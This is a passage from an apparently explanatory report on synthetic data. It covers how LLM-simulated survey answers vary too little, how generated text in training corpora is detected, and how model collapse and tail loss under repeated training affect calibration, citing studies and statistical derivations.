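The largest body of evidence on variation comes from silicon sampling, in which a language model answers a survey as many people, each described by a persona. In 2023, political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas based on 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies and asked how warmly each felt towards various groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. Every average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and the ranking of the groups was mostly right.

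However, the generated answers varied much less than the human ones. The gap between partisans' warmth towards their own side and towards the other had a standard deviation of 31 among humans and 16 in the generated data. The average gap also grew more after 2012 in the generated data than in the human data. A researcher who used the generated answers to plan a survey would conclude that 33 people were enough to detect this growth, while the estimate based on the human data was about 300.

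Models have improved since then, but their answers usually still vary too little. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and had it predict that person's responses in 19 new studies. The predictions had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers on 154 of 164 outcomes, and their correlation with the real person's answers averaged only 0.20. The team also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 still gave the best results overall.

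Peng and colleagues also found that the average generated answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error of a survey of ten people. The studies had about 700 participants each, and the usual formula for 700 answers gives a standard error below 0.04 standard deviations, which greatly understates the error in the generated average.

An overall standard deviation can look nearly right and still hide the problem. Suchecki and Florès (*Answering the persona, not the person*, 2026) created 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey, each with 31 attributes such as country, age, income and personal values. They put 15 questions about each persona to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, then used regression to measure how much of the variation in answers the personas accounted for. The table gives averages over the 15 questions, as shares of the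 variance in the human answers.

| Respondents | Total variance | Variance explained by the persona | Variance left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Gemini's total variance was 87% of the human figure, so a test like Simonsohn's might find little wrong. But most of that variance came from differences between personas. Among people with the same attributes, the variance of Gemini's answers was less than a third of that of real people's answers, and GPT-5-mini's was less than a fifth. Asking GPT-5-mini about the same persona again did not make up for the missing variance, since the variance across repeated answers was only 12% of the human figure.

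The relationships between answers were also too simple. Suchecki and Florès calculated an effective number of dimensions, which would be 15 if the answers to the 15 questions were unrelated and 1 if they all moved together. Human answers scored 9.7, Gemini's 5.0 and GPT-5-mini's 5.3. Someone who knows a few of a person's opinions can therefore guess the rest much more easily if the person is simulated.

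This is a plausible route from synthetic data to overconfident predictions. A student model trained on Gemini's answers to predict what a person with given attributes will say would learn that people with the same attributes differ little. If its errors follow a normal distribution, its 95% ranges would contain a real person's answer at most about 73% of the time, or about 60% for a student of GPT-5-mini. These figures assume that the student's central predictions are as accurate as a regression on the human answers could make them, and worse predictions would lower coverage further. Nobody has reported training such a student. But the mechanism differs from the one in the survey with 900 invented respondents, where only the analyst's error bar was wrong. It may also contribute to the low coverage that Holtdirk and colleagues measured when language models filled in missing survey answers.

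Smaller models have a more basic weakness. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 42 questions in 30 countries. When the persona gave only age and gender, the models' country averages had almost no correlation with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised the typical correlation to 0.52, but adding more personal details did not consistently help. The models could hardly distinguish individuals within a country. Averaging neighbouring countries' real results, which needs no language model, gave more accurate estimates.

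### Describing variety without producing it

A model can have the relevant knowledge and still give answers with little variety. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 attempts. When they asked it to write out the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. They also tested GPT-4o on 100 combinations of a persona and a survey question, with 50 attempts at each. For 57 of the combinations, it gave the same answer every time.

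Raising the temperature can't fix this. For some tasks, GPT-4o preferred one answer so strongly that restoring a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, makes the problem worse. Jang and colleagues measured the distance between requested and actual distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. For the open model OLMo-2, the distance rose from 0.24 before instruction tuning to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after its three stages. Further training of another model on ordinary text and code did not have this effect.

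How a developer asks for synthetic data therefore matters. A student model trained on the 200 answers would learn to give A a probability of 100%, even though its generator could produce the right figure. On 100 real survey questions, asking GPT-4o to describe the distribution of opinion cut the distance between its results and the human ones from 0.46 to 0.22. A developer could sample synthetic answers from the distribution it describes. If the developer needs a separate answer for each simulated person, varying the question's wording and the order of the options also helps, but it reduced the distance by only 21%.

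*Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026) compares data from 15 language models with seven real surveys on five kinds of statistical pattern. It reports preliminary evidence that training for the domain also makes generated populations significantly more realistic. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the unnatural uniformity of current generated data, and a forensic test that depends on that uniformity could stop working.

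### Finding generated text in a training corpus

People who assemble training data from the web have a problem closer to a fraud investigator's, because much generated text is unlabeled. But *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* (2026) reports that posts by nine open-weight models on three social media platforms could be told apart from human posts, even after the researchers tuned the models to sound more human.

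Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a way to screen a whole corpus before training. It uses three signs that resemble the marks of fabricated numbers:

- The text has a narrow vocabulary.
- Rare word sequences are missing, as in the loss of tails over repeated training.
- Several small language models agree unusually closely on how predictable each document is.

A single score combines the three signs to measure how much a corpus differs from a sample of human text, relative to the normal variation in human text. The method needs no access to the generator or examples of its output, but it needs human text from before generated text became common.

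The rate of false alarms depended heavily on how the detection threshold was set. Myakala and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5% on human documents. When they set the threshold from the same 15 documents that defined normal text, they flagged 21% of the encyclopedic, legal and clinical documents. Setting it from 100 separate documents brought the rate to between 4.4% and 6.7% in all six domains. Each domain had only 90 tests, so 4.4% means four false alarms, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 11%. Apart from the source code, which was real, the "human" documents were also templates filled in by a program.

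The detection tests were just as small. Myakala and colleagues compared 12 human documents with 12 generated ones, twice for each generator. The AUROC, the chance that a generated document scores higher than a human one, ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 when the scoring models excluded the generator's own family. The largest generator had 135 million parameters, while the largest K2-Horizon model has nearly 3,000 times as many. In a separate test on sentences written by hand, vocabulary alone ranked the corpora better than the combined score did. Myakala and colleagues have not yet compared their method with existing detectors or tried it on text from repeated training, so these results can't be assumed to hold for the output of a current leading model.

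Removing suspicious text can also do harm. Myakala and colleagues mixed eight invented facts into a partly generated corpus, removed the parts that scored as most suspicious and trained a small model on the rest. The generated text had not stopped the model from learning the facts, so there was no damage to repair. When they removed three quarters of the corpus, the removed text included documents containing the facts, and the model learned fewer of them. They warn that a screen may also flag people who write in a second language or in deliberately plain language. If so, screening meant to protect rare human text could remove some of it.

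### Data that would pass every test

These forensic tests look for data that is too narrow or too regular. A perfect generator would pass them all and still add no evidence. In the survey with 900 invented respondents, the generated answers vary exactly as answers from 900 honest interviews would in a population where 45% agree. Fisher's test detects nothing wrong, and comparing several such datasets wouldn't either. The real share who agree might be 50%, but only interviews with more real people could show that.

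Realistic data can also give wrong answers to the research question. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three language models simulate an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. How closely the simulated answers resembled human ones was only weakly related to how accurately they predicted the effects of the treatments. Choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made these predictions less accurate.

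Conversely, data that fails the tests may still be good for training. A thousand proofs that all use the same method would look unnaturally uniform even if each had been checked and was correct. A text detector may flag a model's rewrite of a reliable textbook, although the facts came from real sources. The tests detect how the data was produced, which is only indirect evidence of how much information it contains.

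A fabricator also intends to deceive, presenting invented records as observations so that readers will count them as evidence. An agency that publishes synthetic records and describes how it made them is not deceiving anyone. If an analyst then counts those records as observations, the analyst has made a mistake, but no one has committed fraud. Unlabelled generated text on the web falls between these cases. The people who post it may not intend to mislead anyone, but a developer can't tell that it was generated unless it carries a watermark or someone has kept a record of its source.

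## Loss of tails and model collapse over repeated training

If developers can't recognise generated text on the web, some of it goes into the next model's training data, and some of that model's output goes into the training data of the model after that. Small errors in each round can then add up to model collapse, which tends to begin in the tails of the distribution.

Research on repeated training usually covers one of two regimes. In the "replace" regime, the developer trains each new model only on the previous model's output. In the "accumulate" regime, the developer keeps all earlier data, including the original real data, and adds each model's output to it.

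### Rare cases that go unsampled

The most basic cause of lost tails is chance. An event with a probability of 1/1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 draws, since (999/1,000)^1,000 is about 0.37. A generator that copies the observed frequencies then gives it a probability of zero, and the event never returns if each new generator is trained only on the previous one's output. If the event appears exactly once, the next generator gives it a probability of 1/1,000, so it again has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 1,000 draws. After ten rounds of 1,000 draws, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%.

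Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that such a loop always ends with one outcome repeated forever. Each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability, so the rare event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of replacing all the others. It therefore disappears in almost every run, even though its average frequency across many runs stays at 1/1,000, just as the urn's average share of heads stayed at 80%.

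When synthetic data accumulates alongside the original data, the 37% risk applies only once, when the original sample is drawn. If that sample includes the event, its record stays in the pool permanently, and every later generator gives it some probability. Generated data will not supply an event that the original sample missed.

A larger sample only shifts the problem to rarer events. With a million draws per round, an event with probability 1/1,000 is safe for a very long time, but a one-in-a-million event has the same 37% chance of vanishing in the first round.

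### Decoding that cuts off unlikely outputs

Developers also remove rare outputs on purpose, because unlikely words are often mistakes. Top-k sampling allows only the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling allows only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p, such as 95%. Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that both methods, like a temperature below 1, prune the tail from the next model's training set.

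The effect compounds quickly. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, one of which has a probability of 1/1,000, and the developer samples at a temperature of 0.7. The rare answer makes up about 1 in 19,000 of the output. If the next model learns that frequency exactly and the developer samples from it at 0.7 again, the rare answer falls to about 1 in 1.3 million. Larger samples can't prevent this, because the loss comes from the temperature setting rather than from chance.

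Decoding can also make the next model overconfident in the ordinary sense. In the earlier example, one round at this temperature raised an answer's probability from 80% to 88%. A second round would raise it to 94% and a third to 98%. If the original 80% was calibrated, the third student would be overconfident by 18 percentage points.

In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) calculate how much error a missing tail causes. In many kinds of data, including word counts, the probability of the i-th most common item is roughly proportional to 1/i^β. Suppose β is 1.5 and a generator produces only the 1,000 most common items. About 2.4% of real cases then lie beyond the cutoff. A model trained on the generator's output that can only recall what it has seen will always fail on those cases, so its error can't fall below that level however much generated data it gets. A generator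 without a deliberate cutoff has a similar limit, set by the size of its own training sample. With a million examples, it covers roughly the 10,000 most common items.

The team confirmed the pattern with a small transformer that learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Large divisors are rare, and a generator trained on the task seldom produced them. Models trained on its output never learned some of the divisors that a model trained on the original data did. In the team's theory, even a small share of real data eventually lets the error fall again, but a smaller share takes longer.

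### Errors that remain with unlimited data

Some tails disappear because the generator can't represent the data or doesn't learn it properly. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of fitting a single normal curve to data with two peaks. Even with infinite data, the curve fills the gap between the peaks and fits neither peak correctly.

Developers stop a diffusion model's generation process slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable, and this leaves a little noise in every output. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) prove in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* that this noise alone causes drift over repeated training, even if the model learns perfectly. If each round includes a fixed share of fresh real data, the output converges to a distribution that has lost more fine structure than coarse structure.

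The formula describes the data by features of increasing order, from the average up to fine details such as separate peaks. With 10% fresh data and a stopping time of 0.01, training keeps about 95% of a first-order feature in the limit of many rounds, but only 66% of a tenth-order one. A single round would have kept 95% of that tenth-order feature. With almost no fresh data, the distribution drifts towards a normal distribution. This kind of collapse blurs the data but doesn't necessarily make it narrower.

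### A normal curve refitted 100 times

The best-known mathematical example of collapse uses the replace regime. Someone draws 100 real values from a normal distribution and calculates their mean and standard deviation. They then draw 100 new values from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, discard the old values, and repeat the process.

Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1, but repeatedly multiplying by such factors usually shrinks a number. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. After 100 rounds, the variance averaged across many runs still equals the true variance, but the median standard deviation is about 0.6 times the true value. Runs differ a lot, and about a quarter end with a standard deviation above the true value.

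A modest loss of spread removes most of the tail. In the real distribution, 27 in 10,000 values are more than three standard deviations from the average. If the average doesn't change, a typical generator produces values that far out 16 times in 10,000 after ten rounds of training, about once in 10,000 after 50, and less than once in a million after 100.

However, each round moves the average in a random direction by about a tenth of the current standard deviation. After 100 rounds, the distance moved has a standard deviation across runs equal to one standard deviation of the original data. This drift, combined with the shrinkage, affects the two tails unequally. If the center has moved up by one standard deviation and the spread has shrunk to 0.6 of its original value, the generator produces values from the original upper tail about a third as often as it should, and almost none from the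 lower tail.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that, as the rounds continue, the spread of the fitted distribution shrinks to zero and its expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the distance grows because the average wanders, not because the tails vanish. In nearly every run, the average eventually stops moving because its steps shrink along with the spread. The expected distance keeps growing only because the spread expands in a few runs.

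This loop makes the model's own forecasts overconfident, which the survey with 900 invented respondents did not. After 100 rounds, a typical generator's 95% range for the next value contains about 76% of real values if its center is right, and about 56% if the center is off by one standard deviation. The damage depends on the number of rounds relative to the sample size. With 10,000 values per round instead of 100, the typical spread after 100 rounds would still be 99.5% of the true spread.

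### Keeping all the earlier data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens when old data is kept. The answer is easiest to derive for an average. Suppose n real values have a standard deviation of σ. Their average differs from the true average by a random error e₁, with variance σ²/n.

In the second round, someone generates n values around that average and adds them to the real ones. The average of the new values differs from the first average by another random error, e₂, but they make up only half the pool, so the pooled average moves by e₂/2. In the third round, the new values make up a third of the pool, and the average moves by e₃/3. After G rounds, counting the real data as the first, the total error is

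e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + e_G/G

The errors are independent and each has variance σ²/n, so the variance of the pooled average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When each generation's data replaces the earlier data, each new error counts in full, so the variance is G × σ²/n, which grows without limit as G increases.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the bound for linear regression. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends it to logistic regression and many other standard models, if the samples are large. Dey and Donoho also show that the fitted variance no longer shrinks to zero. With 100 values per round, their result implies that the fitted standard deviation typically stays within about 9% of the true one, no matter how many rounds there are. The fitted distribution therefore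 keeps its tails, although their size is uncertain.

Experiments with neural networks mostly show the same pattern. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories, and then trained new models on the output. Error on held-out stories rose with each round when generated stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. Part of the advantage might have come from the larger datasets, so they also tried replacing the data with ever larger sets of purely generated stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly. The "real" stories in this experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the study tests whether repeated training preserves the starting data, not whether that data represents the world.

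Image models did less well, with error rising slowly instead of levelling off as generated faces accumulated in the training data. The later models still produced both men and women but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses and accessories. So the average error can stay acceptable while some of the tail disappears.

### A stable estimate with a worsening error bar

The π²/6 bound applies only to the actual error, which can differ from the error an analyst would report. After G rounds of accumulation, the pool contains G × n records. An analyst who counts them all as observations reports a variance of σ²/(G × n), while the actual variance is between 1 and 1.64 times σ²/n. As G grows, the reported standard error keeps shrinking, while the actual one rises slightly and then stays almost constant.

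The table compares standard errors in the two regimes, expressed as multiples of the real sample's standard error. The figures apply to samples large enough for the spread to stay roughly constant.

| Round | Replace: actual | Replace: naive | Replace: coverage of 95% interval | Accumulate: actual | Accumulate: naive | Accumulate: coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (real data) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
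| 2 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 83% | 1.12 | 0.71 | 78% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.00 | 46% | 1.24 | 0.32 | 38% |
| 100 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 16% | 1.28 | 0.10 | 12% |

After ten rounds of accumulation, the naive standard error is about a quarter of the actual one. For a large number of rounds G, the actual standard error is about 1.28 × √G times the naive one, so the understatement grows without limit. It is slightly worse than when each round's data replaces the last, where the factor is √G. Accumulating data gives a much better estimate than replacing it, but an analyst who trusts the usual formula will be more overconfident in that estimate.

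Dey and Donoho express the bound as efficiency, with the accumulated pool always at least 60% as efficient as the real data alone. If the loop starts with 100 real values, the pool after ten rounds contains 1,000 records, but its average is only as precise as the average of about 65 real values. The generated records have added noise and no information, as premise 1 of the argument about synthetic data requires, but the formula mistakenly counts all 1,000 records.

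An analyst who knew the number of rounds, G, could correct the error bar by multiplying it by √(G × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/G²)), but people who collect text from the web don't know how many rounds it has been through.

Forecasts stay much better calibrated than error bars. With 100 values per round, the 95% range of a generator fitted to the accumulated pool after ten rounds still contains between 94% and 95% of real values, because the generator's center and spread are both nearly right. Accumulation therefore avoids collapse and keeps the model's predictions close to calibrated, so this is another case where premise 3 holds but premise 4 does not.

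### Eight definitions of collapse

Researchers disagree about whether model collapse threatens future AI models, partly because they use the term for different things. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions:

1. a catastrophic rise in average error on real data
2. any rise in that error
3. error that grows without limit over repeated rounds
4. variance that shrinks towards zero
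5. a change in the scaling law, which describes how error falls as training data grows
6. the disappearance or merging of modes, the main clusters in the data
7. the disappearance of the tail
8. the appearance of hallucinated data, unlike anything in the real distribution

In the accumulating loop, the variance of the average rises by up to 64%, which counts as collapse under the second definition but not the third. Two research teams once drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, which showed an image model's error doubling over five rounds and then levelling off, because they defined collapse differently. None of the eight definitions concerns calibration or the length of an error bar, so a paper can show that a training loop avoids collapse without providing evidence about overconfidence.

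The case for concern rests mainly on work by Shumailov and colleagues and on several papers by Dohmatob and colleagues. Shumailov's team fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then repeatedly fine-tuned new copies on generated text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. Training on generated text reversed part of this improvement, and later models produced more and more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. They also produced some text that the first model would never have produced, such as a passage about medieval church architecture that ended in a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

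Two features of that experiment limit how far its results apply to larger systems. The team generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so removes unlikely ones. Also, when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the π²/6 bound. They prove that even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can stop improving the model. They study regression on a mixture of real data and synthetic data that follows a slightly different rule. With unlimited data, the fitted model is an average of the two rules, weighted by their shares. If the synthetic share is p, the squared error never falls below

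p² × (average squared difference between the two rules)

The two results differ because they make different assumptions about the generator. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that it makes only random errors, which average out as the pool grows, while *Strong Model Collapse* assumes a bias that adding data doesn't reduce. Real generators have both kinds of error. When synthetic data makes up 1% of the total, the error floor is one ten-thousandth of the squared difference between the rules, and at 50% it is a quarter. A 1% share is enough to change the scaling law (the fifth definition) but would rarely be catastrophic (the first).

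Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results come from unrealistic experiments. Developers don't discard their existing data after training a model, and they don't train the next one only on its predecessor's output. Training sets have grown (Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model and 15 trillion for its third), and developers have become better at filtering them. Real and generated text accumulate together, even if the real share is falling. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore don't expect error to rise catastrophically or grow without limit.

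They also consider how long collapse would take. In the simple loop that copies observed frequencies, the expected number of rounds until one outcome remains is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy of the original data. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before that happened. But this argument applies to total collapse, not to the loss of rare facts. A fact that appears once in the data still has a 37% chance of vanishing in the next round of replacement, whatever the size of the dataset.

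The case for accumulation has gaps too. Much of the evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers, since Schaeffer and Dey both helped lead the work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. Developers also often train on only part of the available data. When Dey and Donoho simulated training each round on a fixed-size random sample of the accumulated data, the error seemed to level off at a higher value than with all the data, but they couldn't tell whether it was still rising slowly.

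The two sides agree that repeated training loses the tails of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that "real tail data and modes will be lost", although they don't know how much or how fast. They note that the loss may fall hardest on disadvantaged groups, as do Shumailov and colleagues. The remaining dispute is mostly about average performance, which can stay good while rare cases disappear.

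### Forecasting the loss of a rare group

Counting rare cases in a generator's output doesn't always reveal this loss. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators on small pictures of clothing and accessories, with bags as the rare group. Each round combined fresh real images with output from the previous model, some of it with added noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. The noise had caused the classifier to label images of other items as bags and had made the images of actual bags less typical.

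Zhang and colleagues forecast the outcome of six-round loops from single rounds, because running hundreds of loops for every possible mixture of real and generated data would take a lot of computation. They first measure how a generator responds to training sets with different numbers of rare examples. They then calculate the exact probability of drawing each number of rare examples in each round, and combine the two to estimate the chance that the core of the rare group will end below half its true share.

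The team finalized the forecasts before running the full loops. With 128 training examples per round, the predicted risk was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten simple generators. For the tenth, a standard version of the diffusion method DDIM, the error was 16.4 points because its behaviour kept changing from round to round, which single-round measurements did not capture. No one has yet shown that such forecasts work for large language models, whose rare groups are far more numerous and harder to define.

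### Medical records

The most striking claims about overconfidence come from a medical study, *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (January 2026). He, Xiang and colleagues trained several kinds of model on medical records, then trained new models on the output for four more rounds. Each new model started from the same pretrained network, so the damage came from the data and not from prolonged training.

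In one experiment, a language model learned from 216,307 chest X-ray reports. By the fourth round of training on synthetic data, its vocabulary had fallen from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sampled reports, while common findings such as pneumonia remained.

In another experiment, a model trained on its predecessor's reports wrote reports on 9,781 real X-rays. The rate of false reassurance, in which a report said there were no acute findings although the X-ray showed a critical abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. By the end, fewer than 1% of the reports were unique. The paper's results for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, conflict. In one analysis, its detection rate fell from 82% to 30%, while in another, the share of images in which the model reported it rose from 34% to 95%.

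He et al. describe these models as falsely confident, and their main evidence is perplexity. After four rounds of training on 5,000 reports each, a small language model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own text and 211.5 on real reports. The second figure varied widely, with a spread of 209. For a model trained on real reports, that figure was about 5.4.

The main experiments used only synthetic reports after the first round, the purest form of the replace regime. They also used decoding settings that cut off unlikely words, so at least two causes of tail loss operated together. Making a quarter of each training set real reduced perplexity on real reports from 211.5 to 8.2, but the model's own reports then used only 43 different words, compared with 62 in the purely synthetic loop. A model can evidently regain much of its ability to predict real text and still write with almost no variety,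 possibly because the decoding settings cut off words it has learned to predict. Increasing the synthetic text to five times its original volume raised perplexity on real reports to 346.6.

A model's perplexity on its own output measures how predictable that output is. A perplexity of 1.08 means that the model gave the tokens in its own text a geometric mean probability of about 93%. Any model that writes nearly the same report every time will score close to 1. The score doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't compare the reports with facts about the patients.

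The high perplexity on real reports is more informative, since it shows that the model gave the real words very little probability, but it doesn't show that the model was confident in other words. A model that spread its probability evenly over 211 words at every step, always including the right one, would have a perplexity of 211 and be very unsure. To show overconfidence, researchers would have to measure how much probability the model gave to the word it rated most likely at each step in real reports, and how often that word was correct.

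False reassurance is closer to what patients and doctors care about, but it doesn't measure calibration either. The reports stated findings without probabilities, so the rise to 40.3% shows that the model missed more disease but doesn't show that it was more certain when it did. A doctor may still read "no acute findings" as near certainty.

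## Measured effects of synthetic training data on calibration

Few studies of repeated training compare a model's stated probabilities with how often it is right, both before and after training on synthetic data. The most detailed measurements come from one small language model.

### Five rounds of training on a model's own answers

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on its own short answers to 3,000 general-knowledge questions. The resulting model answered the same questions again, and its new answers replaced the previous ones as training data. They continued this cycle for five rounds without checking the answers, and ran the full experiment three times with different random seeds.

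The test had 600 multiple-choice exam questions that did not overlap with the training questions. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter of its chosen option, adjusted for any general preference for particular letters.

The original model's average confidence was 96.3%, but only 57.3% of its answers were right, so further damage to its calibration would have been hard to see. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated it first, using a temperature of about 10.5 fitted on half the questions, and applied the same temperature to the later models. They measured confidence on the other half. A gap between confidence and accuracy after training would then show how far the training had moved the model from a calibrated start.

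After five rounds, accuracy (from 0.573 to 0.567) and AUROC (from 0.711 to 0.704) had hardly changed. But average confidence was now about 5 percentage points (0.049) above accuracy, and the gap was similar in all three runs. Among the fifth of the questions on which the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.800, which is about eight more wrong answers out of 120. Average precision, which gives most weight to the most confident answers, fell in all three runs by more than chance would explain.

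Training on synthetic data in this loop pushed confidence above accuracy, as premise 4 predicts, but the effect was small compared with the model's existing overconfidence. Without the temperature correction, confidence exceeded accuracy by 39 points before the loop began, and five rounds raised the ECE by only 0.015.

With the correction, the ECE was 0.074 at the start and 0.090 at the end, but chance accounts for most of both figures. With 300 questions split into ten equal groups, even a perfectly calibrated model typically scores about 0.07, because ECE ignores the sign of each group's error and random deviations add up instead of cancelling. The signed gap between average confidence and accuracy is a better measure here.

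### Why exact samples should leave confidence unchanged

A model that trains on its own answers might seem bound to become surer of them. Sumit and colleagues show that it isn't. Training on an answer y moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives to that answer. This direction is the gradient, written ∇ log p(y), and by the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm it equals ∇p(y) / p(y). If the answers are exact samples from the model, answer y turns up with probability p(y), so the average push is

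Σ p(y) × ∇p(y) / p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the sum has no gradient.

Suppose the model answers yes with probability 80%. Training on a sampled yes raises the log-odds of yes in proportion to 0.2, and training on a sampled no lowers them in proportion to 0.8. Weighted by how often each answer is sampled, these changes average to 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

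The result holds only for the average update, and only when the training data are exact samples from the current model. The training loop departed from these conditions in two ways, both of which made the model more confident.

One cause was truncated sampling. The team used top-p sampling at 95%, so the sampler always chose the most likely token when the model gave it a probability of at least 95%. The training data therefore lacked the rare alternatives that should have pushed that probability back down. The share of tokens affected rose from 73% in the first round to 90% after five rounds, because the model reached the 95% threshold more often as it became more confident.

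The other was repetition. The team sampled one answer to each question and trained on it twice. For example, a model might give yes a probability of 80% on each of 1,000 questions, and sample 800 yeses and 200 noes. If training moves each probability a tenth of the way towards the sampled answer, yes rises to 82% on 800 questions and falls to 72% on 200. Yes is still the likelier answer to every question, and the model's average confidence is still 80%. If training moves each probability halfway, yes rises to 90% on 800 questions and falls to 40% on 200. The average probability of yes is still 80%, but no is now the likelier answer to 200 questions, at 60%, so the model's average confidence in the likelier answer rises to 84%.

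Sumit and colleagues tested both causes by removing them. They measured the entropy of the model's answers to the training questions. This entropy falls as the model becomes more certain of each token.

| Training in each round | Sampling | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, twice | Truncated | 79.5% |
| All answers, twice | Exact | 85.6% |
| Half the answers, twice | Truncated | 88.1% |
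| All answers, once | Truncated | 94.4% |
| All answers, once | Exact | 100.3% |

Entropy fell by 60% over four rounds of the standard loop. Training twice on half the answers takes as many steps as training once on all of them, so the difference between 88.1% and 94.4% comes from repetition, not the amount of training. Entropy stayed level without repetition or truncation, as the derivation predicts, but the team ran that version and the other exact-sampling version only once each.

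As premise 2 of the argument about synthetic data states, training on a sampled answer counts it as an observation. But counting an exact sample once did not make the model more confident in its own answers. Most of the increase in confidence came from counting the same sample twice.

However, the derivation doesn't guarantee calibration on other kinds of question. In the run with level entropy, confidence on the multiple-choice test ended 7.3 points below accuracy. Sumit and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence rose when it trained on tokens it already predicted confidently and fell when it trained on tokens it was unsure of.

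### What the remedies did to confidence

Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent model collapse, and usually judge them by accuracy or by how much of the original distribution they preserve. Sumit and colleagues measured how several of these methods affect confidence. The table gives averages over three runs after five rounds. Positive gaps mean overconfidence relative to the calibrated start, and negative gaps mean underconfidence.

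| Method | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | AUROC | Accuracy of the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.711 | 0.867 |
| Standard loop | +4.9 | 0.704 | 0.800 |
| Half the answers, twice | −0.3 | 0.721 | 0.817 |
| All answers, once | −1.7 | 0.727 | 0.844 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −1.9 | 0.714 | 0.831 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.0 | 0.715 | 0.831 |
| Two exact samples per question | −6.9 | 0.742 | 0.883 |
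| Focal loss | −13.2 | 0.742 | 0.908 |
| Half reference answers | −19.0 | 0.720 | 0.881 |

Truncated cross-entropy skips tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence, and an entropy bonus rewards less certain predictions. Both methods kept the model close to calibrated, as did a single pass over the answers, but none clearly improved the overall ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Focal loss, which gives confident tokens less weight, and training on two different samples per question improved the ranking but made the model underconfident. Accuracy stayed between 56% and 57% with every method.

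The largest shift, shown in the last row, came from real data. The team replaced half of each round's answers with the datasets' reference answers, a standard defence against collapse, and confidence ended 19 points below accuracy. Reference answers often contain words to which the model had assigned low probability, so training on them spreads the model's probability more widely.

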